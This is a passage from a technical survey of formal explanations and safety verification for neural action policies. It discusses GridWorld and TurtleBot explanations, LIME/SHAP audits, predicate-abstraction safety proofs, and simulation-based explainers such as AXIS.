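For TurtleBot, the team considered only runs in which every action, except perhaps the last, is a turn, so the robot stays in one place for almost the whole run. Each turn is 30 degrees, which is also the angle between neighbouring laser readings, so six of the seven readings shift by one position and one is new. An eight-step run has 72 inputs, but the nine inputs at the start and seven new readings determine all of them. This is why splitting, which ignores these connections, gives such long explanations.

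The transition constraints allow some impossible runs. If the robot turns right and then left, it faces its original direction again and should get its original readings if nothing in the room has moved. But the constraints treat the leftmost reading as new, so the explanation has to hold for any value of that reading. The guarantee is still correct, but the explanation may be longer than necessary.

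A constraint that excludes possible runs is a more serious problem, and the paper contains one for GridWorld. An obstacle two squares ahead gives a reading of ½, which should become 1 when the agent moves one square closer. The printed constraint rules out this move because it limits the sum of the two readings to at most 1. It may be a misprint. If the program used it, the guarantees don't cover runs in which the agent approaches an obstacle this way. Some checks on a recorded run that includes such a move would also pass without testing anything, as happens when an input breaks one of the rules mined from data.

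### Eight steps and five features

The paper illustrates its results with an eight-step GridWorld run that has a smallest explanation of five features. These are some of the location inputs at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth. The other 59 of the 64 inputs can take any values that the transition constraints allow, and the agent still follows the same path.

A person could read this explanation in a few seconds, but not the 64 inputs. It might worry a developer, because it means that nearly all the obstacle readings were irrelevant to the agent's choices. The agent may have learnt a route instead of learning to check for obstacles. The explanation doesn't show whether the agent would hit an obstacle in its path, because the transition constraints exclude moves into an adjacent obstacle, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. To find out, the developer would have to put an obstacle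 on the route and run the policy.

### LIME and SHAP on the same runs

Bassan and colleagues also used their contrastive explanations to test LIME and SHAP. For each execution, they took features chosen by each method, using the same number as in the smallest explanation. They then checked whether these included at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, which is true exactly when they guarantee the actions. The table gives the percentage of executions that passed.

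| Steps | GridWorld: LIME | GridWorld: SHAP | TurtleBot: LIME | TurtleBot: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper presents these figures as compelling evidence for formal explanations, but the test is very hard to pass. A set with exactly as many features as the smallest explanation can guarantee the actions only if it is itself a smallest explanation, so one wrong feature is enough to fail. The 2019 audit of LIME was a little more lenient because it allowed as many features as a minimal explanation, which can be larger than the smallest one.

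The test also gets harder with every step. An eight-step GridWorld run has 64 inputs, and there are about 7.6 million ways to choose five of them. LIME and SHAP may also fill some of their top places with repeats of the same feature. The target's position, for example, can matter to the network at every step, so a high score each time would be reasonable, but under the transition constraints only the first mention adds information. The paper doesn't report whether LIME and SHAP had access to those constraints. The fall towards zero on longer runs is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

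The single-step results are more informative because they involve no transitions. Every smallest explanation in GridWorld has at least five features. Picking five of the eight inputs at random would find a particular set of five once in 56 attempts, or 1.8% of the time. SHAP's 2% is hardly better than that, while LIME's 15% is clearly better but still low.

Giving each method the same number of features is a fair way to test whether its top features can serve as a proof, and they almost never can. To judge the ranking itself, one could add features in order of score until the entailment check passes, then compare the number needed with the smallest possible number.

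Limiting the number of features can change the result completely. When Yu and colleagues audited SHAP without limiting the size of its feature sets, 94% of the sets for boosted trees passed.

### Later work on controllers

A k-step explanation covers a fixed number of steps, but many controllers run indefinitely. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe define explanations for infinite runs, in which the features are events such as "user 1 makes a request at time 0". In one of their examples, a biased system shares a resource between two users and never gives user 2 access again once user 1 has made a request. If both users make a request at every step, user 1's first request is enough to explain why user 2 never gets access.

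Some infinite runs have no minimal explanation. Suppose user 1 makes a request at every step and so gets access infinitely often. Any infinite set of these requests guarantees that outcome, and still does after we remove one request, so no such set is minimal. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe solve this by also allowing a statement about time as an explanation, in this case "user 1 makes infinitely many requests". They prove that there is always exactly one least restrictive such statement. However, it describes all the inputs that lead to the outcome, so it is the same for every run with that outcome, just as a lender's whole approval rule is the same for every loan applicant.

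They also report that the hitting-set duality fails in their setting, and they attribute this to the result depending on the system as well as on the property it should satisfy. The infinite runs seem a more likely cause. The system and the property together still define a single function of the inputs, and the usual proof applies to that function when runs are finite. The duality fails when minimal sets don't exist, which can happen when runs are infinite.

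The prototype checked each of seven proposed explanations in about 0.4 seconds, but these were for systems with only a handful of states, not neural networks. To use it on a robot's network, one would first have to model the network and its surroundings as such a system.

Other recent methods give up part of the guarantee or apply only to small problems. *STACHE* is exact because it runs the policy state by state, which is practical only when there are few enough states. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the well-trained policy's decision to pick up the passenger stayed the same in a region of only three states, which differed only in the destination. Its decision to drive south from another position stayed the same across 125 states. A half-trained policy drove the wrong way from that position, and any small change altered its decision. A region's size therefore indicates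 good training only relative to the action, since a taxi should pick up a passenger in very few situations. Extending these regions to whole runs is future work.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies formal methods to a policy that recommends treatment for sepsis. The formal guarantees concern the policy's behaviour. The paper explains the policy by removing one input at a time and measuring how the behaviour changes, and by ranking the inputs by importance. These explanations can show which patient characteristics influence treatment, but not which ones are enough to determine it.

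K-step explanations don't work for policies that choose their actions at random, because no set of features guarantees a single sequence of actions. For these policies, *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) uses a simulator to sample the policy's actions and their consequences, and arranges the results in a tree of possible futures. The tree is guaranteed to identify the policy's most probable action as the number of samples grows without limit, provided one action is more probable than all the others. A tree built from a limited number of samples can still identify the wrong action.

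## Safety proofs, contrastive plans and other ways to question a policy

Formal explanations identify what forced an agent's actions, but a user may have other questions that need different methods. Someone travelling with Yvette, the driver in Selvey and colleagues' example, might ask whether she could ever reach the toll gate with no means of paying, or why she doesn't just buy a pass.

### Proving that a policy is safe

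A policy is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state from any permitted starting state. For Yvette, the unsafe states could be those in which she is at the gate with neither cash nor a pass, and the starting states all those in which she is at home. Her problem is small enough to try every starting state, but most problems are not. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, therefore reason about groups of states:

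1. Choose some predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on a state. States that agree on every predicate form a group.
2. Begin with each group that contains a starting state.
3. Use a solver to find which groups can come next. Group B can follow group A if the policy's action in at least one state of A leads to a state in B.
4. Repeat step 3 for every newly reached group until no new ones appear.
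5. If no reached group contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

Two predicates are enough for Yvette: whether she is at the gate, and whether she can pay, meaning she has cash or a pass.

| At the gate? | Can she pay? | What the policy does | Possible next groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Goes to the cash machine, gets cash or a pass, or drives on if already past the gate | Not at the gate, able to pay or not |
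| No | Yes | Drives towards the destination | At the gate or not, able to pay |
| Yes | Yes | Pays the toll | Not at the gate, able to pay |
| Yes | No | Unsafe | Never reached |

The actions alone would let her drive from the cash machine to the gate without withdrawing anything, so the proof depends on her policy.

Every step of a real run is also a step between groups, so the method never classifies an unsafe policy as safe. But it can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe. For example, if "at the gate" were the only predicate, the group of states at the gate would include some in which she can't pay, so the method would reach that group and could not rule out an unsafe state.

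Each solver check covers one decision and needs only one copy of the network. The usual alternative, bounded model checking, searches for an unsafe run of a given length and needs a copy for every step, like the naive algorithm for explaining plans. Vinzent and colleagues compared the two on policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Bounded model checking quickly found short unsafe runs where they existed, but it could not check runs of more than seven steps in 12 hours, except in a small car-racing problem. With suitable predicates, the new method proved the Blocksworld policies safe from every starting state. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states.

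Much of the speed came from letting whole-number variables take fractional values, which allowed the neural-network verifier Marabou to do the checks. If no fractional solution exists, no whole-number solution does either. If Marabou returns a value such as 2.5 for one of these variables, the method splits the check into two cases, one where the variable is at most 2 and one where it is at least 3.

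A safe policy is not necessarily useful. In this setting, a run ends if the policy picks an inapplicable action, so a policy that gets stuck immediately can still count as safe.

### Choosing predicates with formal explanations

In the 2022 experiments, people supplied the predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) presents a program that finds them automatically. The program starts with no predicates and looks for a path through the groups to an unsafe state. If it finds a real run that follows the path, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, it adds predicates to make the groups finer and tries again. In the paper's tests, this was the only approach that proved any policy safe, although the general-purpose verification tool nuXmv sometimes found unsafe runs faster.

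Some paths are false because the policy acts differently in two states of the same group. Suppose a path requires Yvette to withdraw cash at the machine. Her group contains a sunny Friday on which she would do so, but in the run being checked she arrives on a rainy Monday and buys a pass. To separate these two states, the program adds a predicate for every variable that differs, here the day and the weather, although the day does not influence her choice.

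*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses formal explanations to leave out such variables. It adapts VeriX, which explains image classifiers by deleting pixels one at a time. The adapted method starts from the state in which the policy picks the required action and lets each free variable move up to a fraction ε of the way towards its value in the other state. The variables that must stay fixed to preserve the action form a bounded explanation, and only these get new predicates. A binary search finds the smallest ε, to within a set precision, for which the explanation isn't empty. In Yvette's case, only the weather would get a predicate.

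The results were mixed. At least one of seven versions of the method solved 16 of the 18 test problems:

| How the version chose variables | Number of versions | Problems on which one of them was fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Formal explanation | 3 | 7 |
| All variables that differ | 2 | 5 |
| Most sensitive variable only | 1 | 3 |
| Random | 1 | 1 |

If all seven versions were equally good, any three of them would be expected to win about seven of the 16 problems between them, so seven wins are not evidence of an advantage for explanations.

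Individual times varied widely. With the same rule for choosing where to split a variable's range, explanations reduced the mean time on one six-block problem from about 32,000 to 8,200 seconds, but raised it on a four-block problem from 1,400 to 10,000. A single timeout could account for most of that increase, because each mean covers ten runs and a timeout counted as 24 hours.

The explanations made the choice of predicates more selective. For the smallest network on eight blocks, the program added an average of 11 predicates because of the policy's decisions, compared with 27 without explanations. But it added more predicates for other reasons, so it ended with 62 either way, and it needed 52 rounds instead of 36. Vinzent and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suspect that the test problems were too small to show a difference.

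### Why neither guarantee replaces the other

The explanation {sunny, no cash, no pass, at home} guarantees Yvette's five actions, but the definition doesn't require those actions to be safe. A plan that took her to the gate without money would have a valid explanation too. The explanation also doesn't cover other starting states, such as rainy ones.

One more check can turn an explanation into a safety proof for the runs it covers. When actions have unconditional effects, the partial states in Selvey and colleagues' theorem describe exactly the states the policy can reach at each step. If none of these partial states has an unsafe completion, the plan is safe from every starting state that fits the explanation. Yvette's plan passes this check because the partial state at the gate includes "has cash".

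A safety proof covers more starting states but gives no reason for a particular action. The proof for Yvette would be almost the same if she always bought a pass, and it doesn't show that she drives to the cash machine in the rain only to buy a pass online. But it doesn't require her actions to be predictable. If the weather could change during the drive, her actions would have no explanation, but she would still be able to pay at the gate.

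Explanations can therefore be useful even for a policy proved safe. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2025) add that users may not trust a system on a regulator's guarantee alone if they can't ask why it acted as it did.

### Probabilities and simpler policies

A yes-or-no safety proof is too strict when an unsafe state is possible but very unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead checks whether the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state stays within a chosen limit. A single path may be too unlikely to exceed the limit, so a counterexample can consist of several paths whose combined probability exceeds it. Trying different limits also gives upper and lower bounds on that probability. In the experiments, the method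 produced informative bounds, whereas standard probabilistic verification tools solved almost nothing.

Using a simpler kind of policy also makes verification easier. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests networks whose hidden neurons are logical formulas. Each computes an AND or an OR of yes-or-no inputs, and the last layer scores each action by adding up weights for the formulas that are true. One OR neuron could represent the condition of Yvette's first rule, that she has passed the gate, has a pass or has cash.

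Putrich and colleagues trained these networks to imitate existing neural policies on 26 problems, then applied the same verification method to both. Some networks learnt to copy only the chosen action, while others learnt to copy the scores of all the actions. Verification finished within 24 hours for 5 of the neural policies, 12 of the action-copying networks and 16 of the score-copying ones. In the two most extreme cases, verification time fell from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds.

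Most of the completed checks found the formula policy unsafe. The method proved four score-copying networks and four original policies safe. The original policies were often unsafe too. Verification could not settle 21 of them in time, and sampling found unsafe runs for 18 of those.

The formula policies that were quick to verify may not have been the ones that performed well. Putrich and colleagues compared verification times using the candidate with the best verification result on each problem, but compared performance using the candidate that reached the goal most often. By that measure, action-copying networks generally matched the originals, but on one problem the best score-copying network reached the goal 70 percentage points less often.

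The entailment check also needs an encoding of the policy, so formula policies may be quicker to explain as well as to verify.

### Questions about the model and the plan

Research on explainable planning has mostly concerned conventional planners, which search for a plan using a model of the actions. Model reconciliation, one of its main methods, assumes that a plan puzzles a user because the user has a different model of the problem, and it corrects the user's model so that the plan is consistent with it. Yvette's passenger might think the toll gate accepts bank cards, which would make the trip to the cash machine look pointless. The explanation would be that the gate accepts only cash or a pass.

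This correction may satisfy the passenger, but as Selvey and colleagues point out, it concerns the planning model and not the policy. It would be the same whatever had produced the plan, even a network that had learnt to visit cash machines whenever the sun shines. Model reconciliation also works best when the plan is good, because a correct model of the problem can't justify a pointless action such as Yvette's trip to the machine in the rain.

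Another common method answers questions such as "Why withdraw cash instead of buying a pass?" It finds a plan that includes the user's suggestion and compares it with the original plan. In Yvette's case, the pass costs more unless she expects to use the road several times in a week. Planning researchers call this a contrastive explanation. Unlike a classifier's contrastive explanation, it keeps the starting state the same and changes the plan.

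Selvey and colleagues say this work concerns the space of possible plans and their merits. Comparing plans shows why withdrawing cash is sensible, but a learned policy may never have compared their costs. The policy might withdraw cash only because it is sunny, and comparing the plans would not reveal this.

An older approach, which Baier and colleagues include in their survey, explains an action by its causal links to later actions. For example, withdrawing cash provides the cash needed to pay the toll. This shows what the withdrawal is for, whereas the formal explanation only lists "no cash" as a condition on the starting state. But the link comes from the actions' preconditions and effects, so it too does not depend on how the policy works.

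### Attribution and simulation

Attribution methods examine the policy. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a network's output, and researchers have applied these methods to the networks of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Baier and colleagues object that such methods may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term goal or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

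For example, when Yvette starts her trip at home, the weather doesn't affect her first action, so an attribution method that tests changes in the weather would score it zero. A formal explanation of that action alone would also omit the weather, but the explanation of the whole trip includes "sunny" because the weather affects a later action.

Simulation can also show how consequences unfold over time. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, in which a language model runs tests in a driving simulator to explain why a vehicle acted as it did. The model can remove another vehicle, add one, or make a vehicle act differently from a chosen moment onward. It receives the result, chooses another test, and writes an explanation after at most ten rounds.

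In one scenario, a car changes lanes after another cuts in front of it and slows down. When the model removes the other car, the first one stays in its lane. This is good evidence that the other car caused the lane change, but a few simulations can't show that a set of conditions would guarantee a lane change in every situation. In Yvette's case, a single simulation of a rainy day would show that the weather matters. Showing that the day of the week never matters would require simulating every day with every setting of the other free variables, which an entailment check avoids.

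AXIS needs only a working simulator, whereas a formal explanation needs a logical description of the network and of everything that can happen next. Simulation is therefore easier to apply to traffic with several drivers.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model compared each explanation with an expert's and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. For all five models, AXIS scored higher than the same model without a simulator, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. But the AXIS scores are for the best explanation from any round, chosen partly by the same correctness ratings, while the model without a simulator explained each scenario only once. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this selection.

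AXIS did worse when other drivers behaved irrationally or were hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone followed the rules, so they never tested what would happen if another driver broke them.

### "Why not?" from the geometry of a network

Woods and colleagues explain individual decisions of ReLU networks. Each combination of active neurons (those with a positive total input) and inactive ones corresponds to a region of the input space where the network is a linear function.

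To explain why the network made a decision, their method lists the inequalities that define the region and those that keep the chosen output ahead. It then removes any inequality that follows from the rest. For the two-neuron network used in earlier sections and the input (1, 0), this leaves

x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 > 0

x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.1 > 0

together with the limits on the inputs. The first inequality keeps the second neuron active, and the second keeps the output for class 1 ahead. The condition for the first neuron, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 > 0, is unnecessary because it is the sum of these two.

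These inequalities cover an area of inputs, whereas the abductive explanation {x₁} fixes x₁ at exactly 1. But they can include conditions that the decision doesn't need. The input (0.5, 0) violates the first inequality, yet the outputs are 1.5 and 0, so the class is still 1. Woods and colleagues call their explanations "minimally complete", which means only that every inequality is needed to describe the region.

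To answer "Why not class 2?", the method first looks for an input of class 2 in the same region. Here it would find inputs such as (0.5, 1), so the answer is the second inequality. This shows that class 1 is ahead and that a lower x₁ or a higher x₂ would reduce its lead. If the region contained no input of class 2, the method would switch one neuron on or off, then two, and so on, until it found a region that did. With n neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to try. The search also counts switched neurons instead of measuring the distance between inputs, so it may not find the nearest counterfactual.

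If Yvette's policy were such a network, this method could answer the question about the pass by comparing the policy's scores for withdrawing cash and buying a pass. The answer might show that the choice depends on the weather, which comparing the two plans can't show. However, it would explain only one action, and each inequality could involve every input. For a network with many neurons, the list could be too long to read, as Woods and colleagues acknowledge.

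### Tests with people

Some studies have measured whether explanations help people predict or work with agents. *ATA* (2025) presents a way to train policies so that an abstract policy graph can describe them accurately. Such a graph groups similar states and shows which action the policy takes in each group. In a user study, this method improved the accuracy of people's predictions by 35.7% on average.

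*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) deals with questions about how several agents behave over time. If the behaviour a user asks about is infeasible, the method identifies the reasons. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved performance and satisfaction.

Neither study tested abductive explanations. Selvey and colleagues' experiments involved no participants, and Woods and colleagues say their explanations still need feedback from users and regulators. The closest evidence in the work discussed here is the user study of Anchors, in which rules helped people predict a model's behaviour. But those rules could have exceptions and applied to single decisions, so the study doesn't show that people can use an exact guarantee about a long plan.

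The AXIS experiments, which used a language model in place of human participants, suggest that an explanation can be correct without being useful. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, AXIS explanations scored 4.0 out of 5 for correctness, but the evaluating model identified the vehicle's goal in only 50% of cases after reading them, compared with 56% without an explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the extra detail confused the evaluator, and call for a comparison with human judgements.

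Researchers could test abductive explanations by showing people the conditions for Yvette's trip and asking what she would do on a Monday. The correct answer is the same five actions, because the day isn't among the conditions. They could then ask what she would do in the rain. The explanation doesn't determine this, but some people might wrongly infer from "sunny" that she wouldn't drive to the cash machine. Baier and colleagues note that people more readily attribute agency to systems that act over a sequence of steps, which could make this mistake more likely.

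A study would have to measure trust separately. An explanation that exposes a fault should lower trust in the policy, so the study would have to include both good and bad policies and check whether people can tell them apart.
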